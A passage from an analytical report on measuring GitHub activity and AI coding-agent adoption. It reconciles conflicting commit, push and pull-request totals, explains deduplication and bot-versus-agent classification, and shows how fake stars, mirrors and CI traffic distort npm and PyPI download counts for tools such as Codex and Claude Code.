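The number of commits per push also varies. GitHub's *Still Committing Like Crazy*, a post from the company's early years, gives daily counts of both. On one Friday, developers made 71,830 pushes containing 187,456 commits, or 2.6 per push. The next day, they made 35,405 pushes containing 153,282 commits, or 4.3 per push. Pushes fell by about half, while commits fell by 18%. Smith's figures for September 2026, 7.38 billion commits and 3.35 billion pushes, work out to 2.2 commits per push.

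Counting repositories gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a bank's payment system and can hide large differences in activity. According to EconoTimes, repositories created in the year to September 2026 that had an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub called this a correlation. People probably write instructions for an agent mainly in projects they intend to keep working on.

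### What GitHub's totals count

Published totals of GitHub activity for 2025 range from under one billion to almost thirteen billion.

| Figure | Unit | Projects | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 986 million | Pushes, which GitHub also called commits | Public | September 2024 to August 2025 |
| Close to 5 billion | "Commit pushes", sent and received | Public | 2025 |
| 12.9 billion | Commits | Generally public and private | October 2024 to September 2025 |

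The first figure comes from Octoverse 2025, where GitHub calls it commits in one sentence and pushes in another. It must be pushes, because the report's monthly average of 82.19 million pushes comes to 986 million over twelve months. The report's figures cover only public projects unless it notes otherwise, and GitHub removed the automated accounts it could identify.

The 12.9 billion comes from Octoverse 2026. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that commits rose from that number to 34.3 billion in the year to September 2026. This clears up an apparent contradiction in the press coverage. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* described a sixfold rise to 7.4 billion commits a month, which implies about 1.2 billion in September 2025. That single month would exceed the 986 million that GitHub had reported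 for a whole year. Smith's wording, "more than five times", would put September 2025 a little below 1.5 billion. Either number fits a year of 12.9 billion commits, which averages 1.1 billion a month, so the 986 million counted something else.

The change of unit explains only part of the gap. Smith reports 690 million pushes in September 2025, about seven times the nearly 100 million that Octoverse 2025 reports for August. Private projects probably account for most of this difference. They received 81.5% of contributions in 2025, so including them would multiply a public total by about 5.4. The remaining factor of about 1.3 might come from automated accounts that GitHub used to filter out, or from private projects having a larger share of pushes than of other contributions. EconoTimes does not say which definitions changed when GitHub recalculated its push totals.

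The middle figure comes from *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by GitHub and the team behind the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries. For each country, it adds the commit pushes that public projects sent and received, leaving out automated activity. If a programmer in India pushes to an American project, the push may count as sent for India and as received for the United States, so the world total would include it twice. Halving five billion gives 2.5 billion, or about 2.5 commits for each of the 986 million public pushes, a plausible ratio. But the definition leaves unclear whether a push of ten commits counts as one or ten, so this is only a guess at how the figures fit together.

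Merged pull requests seem to be the most consistent of GitHub's series. Octoverse 2025 reports 402.7 million in 2024 and 518.7 million in 2025. Rojas compares the 1.3 billion of 2026 with the same 402 million, so GitHub apparently did not recalculate the 2024 total. The 2025 report describes these as merges in public repositories, but that can hardly be right. It gives 1.12 billion public contributions of all kinds, including pushed commits and opened pull requests, yet its 986 million pushes and 518.7 million merged pull requests add up to 1.5 billion. The pull request totals therefore probably included private projects all along.

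The number of commits per merged pull request helps show whether the growth in commits only reflects work being split into smaller commits. There were about 25 commits for each merged pull request in the year to September 2025 and 26 in the following year, so splitting explains little of the growth over the whole year. In September 2026 alone, however, commits were more than five times their level of a year earlier and merges were nearly four times theirs, so there were at least a quarter more commits per merge than in September 2025.

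#### The fourteenfold rise that wasn't

In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, posted that GitHub had one billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in the year (quoted in Willison, 2026). The headline of Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) compares the two annual figures, but the one billion is almost certainly the 986 million public pushes, and the weekly figure behind the 14 billion almost certainly includes private commits. Conffab reports 57.8 million public commits in the week of 16 March, which is 21% of 275 million and close to the 18.5% public share of contributions in 2025.

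Like-for-like comparisons suggest that activity had roughly doubled. Public commits rose from 27.7 million a week in late September 2025 to 57.8 million in mid-March, a factor of 2.1. According to Daigle's post, the computing time that projects use on GitHub Actions, the company's continuous integration service, rose by the same factor, from one billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion.

#### A jump in September 2026

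Commit counts from later in 2026 may also mix definitions. GitHub (2026) reported in April that commits had peaked at 1.4 billion a month. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the monthly number had doubled by August. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026) lists 1.4 billion commits for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. By these figures, monthly commits multiplied by 2.5 between August and September.

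These numbers cannot add up to the 34.3 billion that GitHub gives for the year. Suppose that every month from October to April reached the April peak of 1.4 billion, and that every month from May to August reached 2.9 billion. With September's 7.4 billion, the total would still be only

7 × 1.4 + 4 × 2.9 + 7.4 = 28.8 billion,

which is 5.5 billion short. The April and August figures therefore seem to rest on a narrower definition than the annual total. September's figure probably belongs with the annual total, because on its basis September 2025 already had 1.2 to 1.5 billion commits. That would make April 2026 hardly busier than the previous autumn, although GitHub had described a sharp acceleration since December. None of the coverage explains what changed. A forecaster who draws a line through the three months may be extrapolating a change of definition.

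### Why published agent shares differ

Estimates of how much work agents do vary even more than the totals. These are some of the published shares for 2026:

| Source | Share | Numerator | Denominator | Scope | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, from GitHub | 17% | Pull requests that began as an agent's draft (about 18 million) | All pull requests | Generally public and private | March |
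| EconoTimes, from GitHub | Over 40% | The same (110 million) | All pull requests | Generally public and private | September |
| Conffab | 4.5% | Claude Code's commits (2.6 million) | 57.8 million commits | Public | Week of 16 March |
| Conffab | About 5% | Commits by all AI coding tools | The same | Public | Week of 16 March |
| Scan of critical packages | 4.13% | Commits with any AI mark | 308,354 commits | 5,682 repositories | January to June |
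| RedMonk | Under 1% | Commits with an agent as author or co-author | About 24,000 commits | Fifteen projects | January to June |
| Robbes and colleagues | 72% | Projects with any trace of an agent | 12,794 new projects | Public | April |

The 17% and the 5% both describe March 2026, and both can be right because many developers commit straight to the main version and never open a pull request, especially when they work alone. Suppose that in one month people make 950 commits and open 50 pull requests, while agents make 50 commits in 10 pull requests. Agents then account for 17% of pull requests (10 of 60) and 5% of commits (50 of 1,000). If the same agents had committed after nearly every action and made 500 commits, their share of commits would have been 34%, and their share of pull requests would still have been 17%.

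Most contributions go to private projects, so GitHub's percentages largely describe work that Conffab's exclude. Nobody outside GitHub can tell whether companies use agents more in private code than volunteers do in public code, or how much of the gap between the two sets of percentages this would explain.

The wording of GitHub's claim is narrower than many retellings. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, correctly reports that agents start 40% of pull requests. According to Rojas's headline, agents opened 110 million, but a developer can have an agent write the first draft on her laptop and then open the pull request herself. Rojas explains further down that the measure covers drafts by agents that GitHub could detect, so GitHub treats it as a minimum. The share of code that agents wrote could be higher or lower than their share of pull requests. About 87% of agent-started pull requests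 change more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, so they are not mainly trivial edits. But a pull request that an agent started may contain a lot of later human work, and rule-following bots that open thousands of small updates make the denominator larger.

Even within this one series, the comparison with 2025 is weak, because GitHub's published count for that year covers only pull requests from its own agent between May and September, not those from Codex or any other agent. That count was just over one million, well under 1% of the total.

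### Counting each thing once

Duplicates distort both the numerator and the denominator of a share. The most common duplicates are copies of projects. If thirty people fork Ana's library, which has 400 commits, a program that adds up the commits in all 31 repositories will count 12,400 instead of 400. Mirrors, which are copies on other hosts, cause the same problem for anyone who combines data from GitHub and other platforms.

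Git makes copied commits easy to remove. It calculates each commit's ID from the contents, author, time, message and preceding commit, so an exact copy has the same ID in every repository, and an analyst can keep one commit per ID. Counting projects requires deforking, which means grouping repositories that share commits and counting each group once. GitHub labels forks made with its fork button, but not those made by downloading a project and uploading it again. Deforking can also group unrelated projects together. Websites built from the same starter project all share its first commits, for example, so analysts need a rule about how much shared history makes two repositories the same project.

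Comparing commit IDs misses duplicates when developers rebase, which means replaying a branch's commits on top of a newer main version. The edits stay the same, but each commit now follows a different one, so Git gives it a new ID. If the old branch survives in a fork, both versions are counted. Analysts can catch these duplicates by comparing the added and removed lines, for which Git has a built-in fingerprint. This doesn't work when developers squash several commits into one, because the combined commit matches none of its parts. Analysts who need to count squashed work are better off counting merged pull requests.

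One person can also appear as several authors. Ana may commit under her own email address at home, her employer's at work, and one that GitHub supplies when she edits in the browser. Suppose she is the only one of five team members who uses an agent, and she uses it at all three addresses. The true adoption rate is 20%, but the data contain seven authors, three of whom use agents, which gives a rate of 43%. Identity merging addresses this by joining email addresses that belong to the same GitHub account or have matching names, but it can wrongly join two people called Wei Zhang. Analysts must also leave shared addresses out of the merging, such as the one on Claude Code's co-author line, or thousands of its users may be merged into one person.

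A large repository may publish many packages, so analysts who sample from a package registry can count its commits many times. Suppose one repository publishes 40 packages and has 100 commits, 20 of them marked, while another publishes one package and has 100 commits, none marked. Adding up the commits behind each package gives 800 marked commits out of 4,100, or 19.5%. The true share is 20 of 200, or 10%. Analysts can avoid this error by listing the distinct repositories behind the packages and counting each one once.

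The remaining duplicates come from adding groups that overlap. For two sets *A* and *B*, the number of distinct members is

|*A* ∪ *B*| = |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|,

where *A* ∪ *B* is the union, everything in at least one set, and *A* ∩ *B* is the overlap. This rule is called inclusion-exclusion. GitHub's Octoverse 2025 warns readers that counts of contributors in different categories do not sum, since one person can be in several. Yet it also adds 2.6 million TypeScript contributors to 2.6 million Python contributors and reports more than 5.2 million together. That is correct only if nobody uses both languages. With complete overlap there would be about 2.6 million people, and the true number must lie somewhere between.

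Users of AI tools can also be counted more than once. A developer who pays for Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot appears in three vendors' totals, and no vendor can see the overlap from its own records. Estimating the overlap requires data on the same people across tools, for example from a survey or from the accounts on public commits.

Adding the results of two overlapping searches would have overcounted the Claude Code commits in Khosravani and Mockus's census by 2.3% to 3.3%. Let *A* be the commits under the tool's own email address and *B* those with its signature in the message. The census found |*A*| = 28,154 and |*A* ∪ *B*| = 850,157, so 822,003 commits were in *B* only. A signature search alone would have found over 99% of the union, so |*B*| was at least 841,655. The overlap was therefore at least 841,655 − 822,003 = 19,652 commits and at most 28,154, the size of *A*. This means at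 least about 70% of the commits under Claude Code's own address also had its signature. The sum |*A*| + |*B*| would have been between 869,809 and 878,311 commits.

The error is small here because *A* is tiny compared with *B*. Double counting can't change Conffab's figure of about 5% for all AI tools by much either. If that figure came from adding up each tool's commits, any commit that credits both Claude Code and Cursor was counted twice. But Claude Code alone accounts for 4.5%, so the share of distinct commits must be between 4.5% and about 5%.

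## Bots, agents and people

After counting each commit once, an analyst still has to decide whether a person, a bot or a coding agent made it, based on what determined the content of the edit. A person chooses the edits using her own judgement. A bot is an automated account that follows fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same change. In a coding agent, a language model's output determines which files change and how.

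Dependabot, GitHub's updating tool, is clearly a bot. It checks the outside packages a project uses and opens a pull request when one of them has a new version. If Ana's date library uses version 2.1 of a package and version 2.2 comes out, Dependabot proposes changing 2.1 to 2.2, as it would for any other project using version 2.1.

Some commits are harder to classify. Suppose Ana has Claude Code fix a bug and commit the result under her name. This is an agent's commit because the agent chose the edits, but datasets that classify commits by account would attribute it to a person. Ghaleb found AI disclosures in 5% of the pull requests that AIDev labels as human. He also read the forty human-labeled pull requests that his classifier rated most likely to come from an agent. Fourteen disclosed an AI tool, sixteen more had the structured layout typical of agents, and ten gave no clear sign.

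If a developer rewrites thirty of an agent's forty lines before committing, "agent-assisted" is the most accurate label for the commit. Khosravani and Mockus reviewed 146 commits with an agent's signature in the message and judged that the agent had produced 139 of them entirely. But they worked from the message and a link to the project, which don't show what a person edited before committing, so the true number of commits that combine human and agent work is probably higher.

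An agent that runs unsupervised every night is still an agent, because the schedule determines only when it runs. Supervision still matters in practice, so analysts should record it separately. Robbes and colleagues point out that some configuration files list the actions an agent may take without asking, which gives outsiders a rough idea of how much it can do unsupervised.

An account that calls a language model may be acting as a bot or as an agent. If Dependabot used a model to summarise a new version's release notes, a fixed rule would still determine the edit, so it would remain a bot. If the new version broke Ana's tests and a model then edited her code until they passed, those edits would be an agent's work. Because one account can act as a bot in one commit and as an agent in the next, it is safer to classify commits than accounts.

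### How researchers detected bots before agents

Bots were a problem for researchers long before agents, because one automated account can outweigh thousands of people in the data. Dey, Mousavi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code*, mention a GitHub account with 1.1 million commits. They tested several cues for identifying bots and built a detector for World of Code, the archive that Khosravani and Mockus later searched for agents.

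The simplest cue was the account's name. The search matched "bot" only as a separate word, to avoid flagging people called Abbot or Botha. About 99% of the matches were correct, since people rarely pose as bots. But the search found only 25 of 67 author IDs (combinations of a name and an email address) belonging to eleven known bots.

Repeated commit messages were another cue. One bot wrote "update html" on all 739 of its commits. Repetition alone gave an AUC of only 0.70, partly because many people also write "Initial Commit" repeatedly. The range of files worked better, with an AUC of 0.89. Bots touched fewer types of file than people, and the size of their commits varied less.

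Commit times were little help in telling bots from people. Of 454 bots with more than 1,000 commits, 162 were active at roughly the same hours as people, usually because they responded to things people did. Another 100 were active at all hours, and 128 only at a few fixed times of day.

The combined detector found 58 of the 67 known IDs, and six of the nine it missed turned out not to be bots. It did much worse on 10,000 random IDs without "bot" in the name, of which it flagged 1,167. Dey and colleagues checked 100 of the flagged IDs and judged that at least nine were bots, so up to about nine in ten flags were wrong. Bots are rare, roughly 1% of author IDs by this estimate, so even a good detector will flag many accounts that aren't bots. But the nine bots they identified had made 10 to 1,500 times as many commits as the other IDs, so missing them would matter.

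Each of these cues fails on agents:

| Cue | Dependabot | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Commits under its own name | Often commits under its user's name |
| Timing | Follows a schedule | Runs whenever someone starts it, or all night |
| Messages | Fills in a template | Describes each change in new words |
| Files | Mostly edits lists of packages | Edits whatever the task requires |

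Name filters can also put agents in the wrong group. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studied contributors to fifteen frameworks for building AI agents and removed accounts with "copilot" in their names, along with "dependabot". This was sensible because the aim was to count people. But an analyst who used the same filter to count commits would remove those by Copilot's agent as bot work and keep those by Claude Code as human work.

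Agents have habits of wording, and a search for repeated text will catch some of them, but it will often find only the signature that the tool adds. Before Ghaleb deleted these signatures, 84% of Devin's commit messages ran over several lines, compared with 28% afterwards. A user who turns off the signature therefore removes most of that pattern.

Khosravani and Mockus compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The median commit in both groups changed two files. The agent's commits added more lines, with a median of 52 compared with 28, but many people also write commits of that length.

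Khosravani and Mockus used Dependabot to check that their search worked. The search found 475,379 Dependabot commits across 44,731 projects in the October 2025 data. Copilot's agent had made more than twice as many commits in about a year, while Dependabot's went back to 2017. Commits per project don't distinguish the two, since Dependabot averaged 11 and Copilot's agent 13.

The same check suggests that the data may be incomplete. The December 2024 data contained 471,794 Dependabot commits, and the total grew by under 4,000 over the next ten months, after growing by an average of about 60,000 a year. The archive probably had not yet collected many recent commits, a problem that Khosravani and Mockus acknowledge, since Dependabot is unlikely to have almost stopped. If so, the census undercounts agents more than Dependabot, because nearly all of the agents' commits are recent.

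### How the denominator changes the agent share

Suppose people make 60 commits in a month, bots make 20 and agents make 20. The agent share is 20% of all commits, or 25% (20 of 80) if the analyst excludes bots. The two measures can also move differently over time:

| Month | People | Bots | Agents | Agent share, all commits | Agent share, bots excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 25% |
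| Bots check for updates three times as often | 60 | 60 | 20 | 14% | 25% |
| Agents take over all the bots' work | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

In the second row, agents make as many commits as before, but their share of all commits falls because somebody changed a setting in the updater. Excluding bots avoids this error. In the third row, the agent share excluding bots rises from 25% to 40% because agents have replaced bots, although people still make 60 of every 100 commits.

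Classification errors can matter more than either choice. If half of the agents' 20 commits at the starting point carry developers' names and nothing that marks them as agent work, and a name filter removes the other half along with the bots, 70 commits remain. All 70 look human, so the measured agent share is zero.

Khosravani and Mockus excluded bots when they estimated that the share of AI-marked commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. They also excluded projects with no marked commits, which raises the share further. Their 6.7% is therefore not comparable with the 4.13% from the scan of critical packages, which kept such projects.

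### Bought stars, spam repositories and throwaway accounts

Some activity on GitHub isn't software work. Stars are the easiest thing to fake, since each takes one click. According to *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026), people star projects to bookmark them, recommend them to followers or show support, and owners want stars because they make a project more visible. Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, although GitHub forbids this.

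The main study of the trade in fake stars is by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. They searched an archive of GitHub's public events from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars, for two patterns. One is the throwaway account, which stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. The other is a group of accounts that star the same projects together. A group had to include at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within a 30-day window, which could differ between repositories. This pattern rarely arises by chance, and merchants who promise quick delivery can hardly avoid producing it.

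The search found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them from groups of accounts acting together. The owners of many of those repositories had probably not bought any, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than a tenth of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of the new stars. That left 18,617 repositories, 3.81 million stars and about 301,000 accounts. The six million in the paper's title is the count before this filter.

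Nobody outside GitHub can confirm that a star is fake, so He and colleagues tested their method indirectly. The method found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories left after filtering had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. Without the filter, only 14% of the repositories that the throwaway pattern flagged had disappeared, so that pattern alone is weak evidence.

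Fake stars were only around 1% of all stars, but they were concentrated in new projects. In July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake star campaign. Of these repositories, 84% were active for under ten days, and the names of the deleted ones suggest malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools.

Fake accounts can also inflate counts of coding activity. About 15% of the accounts in these campaigns, or some 44,000, also pushed code and created repositories, some seemingly to look real. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a classification of abuse on GitHub, lists automatic updates among the tricks for attracting attention, since people searching for software tend to prefer recently updated projects. Each such update adds a commit unrelated to engineering.

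Buying stars does little for the buyer. In one study, He and colleagues estimated that 1% more fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more real stars, and with slightly fewer real stars later on. In an experiment, which gives better evidence of causation, Shen and colleagues bought stars for randomly chosen repositories of new Python packages and found no clear effect on downloads.

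More recent reports show that the abuse has continued. In June 2026, *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) described cryptocurrency-stealing malware disguised with fake stars. In December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a larger campaign aimed at gamers. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) described what seems to be the same campaign, with a new malicious repository every 30 seconds, which would be 2,880 a day. Some attackers use real people's accounts, which filters for new or empty accounts will not catch. In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

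Fake stars are especially hard to identify on popular AI projects because a surge of real interest can look like fraud. Zhang and colleagues flagged a star as anomalous if at least two of three things were true: the account was at most a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received 50 or more stars in the same hour. They flagged 27.7% of the stars of Langflow, a tool for building agents, and 16.8% of those of AutoGPT, an early agent that became hugely popular in April 2023.

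In Zhang and colleagues' data, 61% of AutoGPT's stars arrived in busy hours and 28% came from accounts with empty profiles. If the two were unrelated, 17% of its stars would meet both conditions without any fraud, which is close to the observed figure. Langflow looks more suspicious, since 27% of its stars came from accounts at most a week old, compared with under 3% for AutoGPT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news of IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company may have attracted attention, and they don't claim that anyone bought the stars.

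Purchased stars probably distort estimates of AI adoption only slightly when those estimates use stars to select projects. Anyone can buy the ten stars that Robbes and colleagues require, but few repositories that last only ten days would also meet the study's minimums for commits and lines of code.

### Noise or the change itself

Researchers disagree about whether to remove automated activity. Dey and colleagues argue for removing bots from studies of developers, because bots distort estimates of team size and productivity. Robbes and colleagues argue that research on human contributions should exclude agents, much as it excludes bots, but they also ask what would count as a human contribution if everybody used agents.

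Removing agent activity from the data would remove the effect that a study of AI's impact on software work is meant to measure. The removal would also be incomplete, because analysts can exclude only the agent work they can identify. The rest would be counted as human work, making developers look more productive than they are. There is a similar case for keeping bots, since handing routine updates to Dependabot was itself a change in how developers worked.

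Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is clear:

| Commits counted | Question answered |
|---|---|
| All | How much activity must the platform handle? |
| Bots' and agents', as a share of all | How much of the activity is automated by any means? |
| Agents', as a share of people's and agents' | How much of the work that fixed rules don't cover do agents do? |
| People's only | How much do people still do themselves? |

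The last question is the hardest to answer from public data, because it requires finding every unmarked agent commit. For the other questions, analysts should publish separate counts for people, bots and agents, so that readers can calculate whichever share they need.

Spam belongs only in the first row. GitHub deletes much of it within months, which can distort trends. A count of the projects that exist today leaves out most of the spam from 2024 but includes last week's, so comparing the two periods would show growth even if nothing had changed.

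## Package downloads and releases

Package registries publish download counts for finished software. The counts are easy to get, but people often misread them. They can look like a better guide to demand for an AI tool than data from code hosts, which record what developers do to their projects.

### What a registry counts

npm's 2014 post *numeric precision matters* defines a download as any successful response in which npm's servers deliver a package file. PyPI shows no download counts on its own site, but a program called Linehaul adds a row to a public database for each download, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Each row records the time, the package, its version and the program that fetched it, such as pip, Python's usual installer. Neither count shows how many people downloaded a package or whether anyone ran it.

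| What happens | Downloads logged |
|---|---|
| Ana reinstalls a version that she has installed before | Usually none, because her computer kept a copy |
| A test server that starts blank each time installs a package 200 times | 200 |
| A mirror, which is a copy of the whole registry, picks up a new version | 1 |
| 500 employees install that version from their company's mirror | None |
| Somebody installs a program that depends on the package | 1 for the package, though she may never have heard of it |

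npm advised authors to treat the counts as a rough sign of popularity and not as a number of users. PyPI asks organisations that download a lot to set up their own mirror or cache, so a company that starts using a package more heavily can end up lowering its count.

Suppose Ana publishes one new version of her date library a month, and each of its 2,000 users downloads each version once. That makes 2,000 downloads a month. The hotel company has one project that uses the library. Its developers push 25 times a day, and each push starts eight test jobs on different combinations of operating system and language version. Every job runs on a fresh virtual machine and downloads the library again. That makes 25 × 8 × 30 = 6,000 downloads a month, three times as many as from all the other users together.

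If the company then gives the project to a coding agent that pushes after nearly every action, and pushes rise to 250 a day, the library's monthly count goes from 8,000 to 62,000 without any new users. If an engineer then sets the test machines to keep a copy of the library, the count falls to about 2,000. Coding agents can therefore inflate the downloads of any package that busy projects test with, even if the package has nothing to do with AI.

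Something similar seems to happen to scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. *PyPI in the face*, by Estève, compares its roughly 100 million downloads a month with the 1.2 million people who visit its website. On one day in May 2025, more than half of the downloads came from machines running Amazon Linux, an operating system for Amazon's cloud servers. The release with the most downloads in 2025 dated from Christmas Day 2021, which suggests that cloud jobs set up years ago reinstall the same version on every run. PyPI's database has a field that marks automated builds, but the field flagged only 10–15% of scikit-learn's downloads, so filtering on it would leave most of this traffic in.

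Scikit-learn requires another package, joblib, so joblib should have at least as many downloads. But in May 2025, joblib had 87 million downloads and scikit-learn had 102 million. Estève offers several guesses about why and doesn't settle on any of them.

Mirrors are the bigger problem for a new package. Estève's figures for skore, a young companion to scikit-learn, show total downloads rising 66%, from 2,214 in March 2025 to 3,670 in June. Downloads by pip and uv, the programs people normally install packages with, quadrupled from 642 to 2,625, while downloads by mirrors and scripts, which had made up most of the March total, fell. The website PyPI Stats warns that mirrors inflate the counts of rarely downloaded packages and hide some downloads of popular ones.

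Logging errors can also distort long-term download trends. The Python Packaging User Guide's sample queries show 2.3 million downloads of pytest, a testing tool, in December 2017 and 26.2 million in a later thirty-day period. Until 26 July 2018, a bug in Linehaul, the software that logs downloads, made it report roughly a tenth of the true number, so the bug fix may account for almost all of that elevenfold rise.

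### Codex and Claude Code on npm

In the week to 8 November 2026, npm recorded 25.9 million downloads of Codex and 14.2 million of Claude Code, according to Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex* and *Claude Code*, two pages from a site that tracks coding agents. The gap may come entirely from how the two companies name their files, so it does not show that Codex has nearly twice as many users.

Installing Claude Code or Codex through npm downloads a small package and then a larger one containing the program for the user's type of computer. Anthropic gives the larger package its own name, so an installation adds one download to Claude Code's count. OpenAI publishes the larger files as versions of the Codex package, so an installation adds two to Codex's count. OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explained in February 2026, in *Use @openai/codex dist-tags for platform binaries instead of separate package names*,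 that the company did not want to maintain an extra npm package for each type of computer. OpenAI had made this change by April, when the security company Socket was listing a Windows file as a version of Codex.

By npm's definition, each fresh installation of Codex should then count as two downloads. Halving the November figure gives about 13 million, slightly fewer than Claude Code's. The new naming would also have roughly doubled Codex's count when it took effect, even if use stayed the same.

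#### The week Codex "overtook" Claude Code

TickerTrends' *OpenAI Codex Surpasses Claude Code in Downloads Following April 30 Inflection* counted 86.1 million Codex downloads in the week to 3 May 2026, fifteen times the previous week's number, and 7.2 million Claude Code downloads, down 38%. TickerTrends, a data company, attributed the change to a Codex release on 30 April that let the agent pursue a goal across several sessions, and to Claude Code's tighter usage limits. The venture capital firm a16z reported the surge in its newsletter *Charts of the Week* and concluded that great apps ship quickly, but acknowledged that its comparison covered a single day.

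Automated traffic explains the spike in Codex downloads much better than a rush of new users does. Amplifying's *npm downloads* shows daily downloads jumping from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million on 30 April and returning to normal after 6 May. Amplifying suspects that build systems fetched the new release over and over. New users could also cause a brief spike, because people install a tool once, but this one was too large. Amplifying's totals with and without the burst differ by 201 million downloads, while OpenAI put Codex's weekly users at just over 5 million a month later, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). Even at two downloads per installation, each of those users would have had to install Codex twenty times in a week. In early November, that week still accounted for 30% of all Codex downloads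 since launch.

#### Claude Code's own installer

Claude Code's fall in the same spring is harder to explain. Anthropic now lists npm among the advanced options and recommends its own installer, which downloads the same program and all later updates without using npm. If 1,000 people have Claude Code from npm and each updates three times a week, npm records 3,000 downloads a week. If 400 of them switch to Anthropic's installer, npm records 1,800, a drop of 40%, although all 1,000 still use the tool.

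Amplifying attributes the whole fall in weekly downloads, from about 13 million to 8 million in late April, to this switch. Revenue data support that view. *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion by June, which would be surprising if more than a third of its users had just left.

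The move to a native installer fits the timing of April's fall in npm downloads less well. *Migrating Claude Code from npm Global Install to Native Install* (Shigeoka, 2026) quotes a notice that Claude Code was already displaying in January: "Claude Code has switched from npm to native installer." An archived February copy of Anthropic's documentation, *System requirements*, calls the npm route deprecated. Yet the npm count was still about 13 million a week in April, and in the week to 23 August it reached a record 22.6 million, according to Amplifying. The npm count misses people who use the native installer, but outsiders can't tell how many there are or how much of April's fall they explain.

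The August peak also shows that a growth rate from one tracker is weak evidence. On 22 August, in the same week that Claude Code's npm downloads reached their record, 虎嗅网 relayed TickerTrends' estimate that Claude Code had grown 5.2% in four weeks and Codex 20.8%. 虎嗅网 suggested that Claude Code was running out of developers who were easy to win over.

Codex's npm count is also becoming incomplete. By August, the installation instructions that Socket reproduces listed OpenAI's own installer first and npm second. The count also can't be converted into users with a fixed ratio. OpenAI reported 1.6 million Codex users in early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*), and the later user figures come from Constellation Research and 虎嗅网.

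| 2026 | Codex downloads from npm in a week | Users reported | Downloads per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2.1 million (Socket) | 1.6 million | 1.3 |
| June | 9.8 million (Amplifying) | Over 5 million | Just under 2 |
| August | 16.1 million (Amplifying) | About 20 million | 0.8 |

The August user figure seems to include people who use OpenAI's agents for office work, many of whom would never use npm. Applying June's ratio of users to downloads to August's downloads would have given an estimate of 8 million users.

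### Software built on AI

Registries also distribute model-access libraries, which let a program send requests to an AI company's models. If the hotel company adds a chatbot to its website, the site will probably use the OpenAI or Anthropic library, even if a person typed all the code. Ana's date library needs neither, even if she writes all of it with Claude Code. Downloads of these packages therefore give some indication of how much software calls a model when it runs, but almost none of how people write software.

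Download counts for the model providers' libraries are easy to mistake for those of the coding tools because the figures and names are similar. Agent Scout (2026) counted 20.9 million weekly npm downloads for the OpenAI library and 17.8 million for Anthropic's in early May. By June the two were nearly equal, at 24.8 and 24.9 million, according to the newsletter Builder Radar. A library for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, had 35.5 million. The counts overlap a little because installing a coding agent that depends on one of these libraries may also download the library.

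Agent Scout thought the May figures showed developers moving towards using several companies' models, partly because downloads of the library from Mistral, a French AI company, had risen 58.9% in a week, an increase of about 1.4 million, to 3.7 million. The hotel company's agent produces 2,000 downloads a day, or 14,000 a week, so a hundred companies with similar test systems could have produced the entire rise. Several months of growth would be much better evidence than one week, particularly the week when Codex's count rose fifteenfold.

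### Releases and the missing AI boom

Releases are a useful second signal, because test servers, caches and mirrors don't affect how many versions a maintainer publishes. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), of the AI lab Answer.AI, used PyPI to test claims that AI makes developers two, ten or a hundred times as productive. They reasoned that if developers had become that much more productive, and the world wanted more software, PyPI should have many more new packages or updates.

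Gallagher and Dimmendaal found no surge in new packages up to the end of 2025. PyPI gained about 5,000 to 15,000 packages a month, and the chart shows no change in trend after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They attribute a few spikes to spam and malware, citing PyPI's report on malicious uploads.

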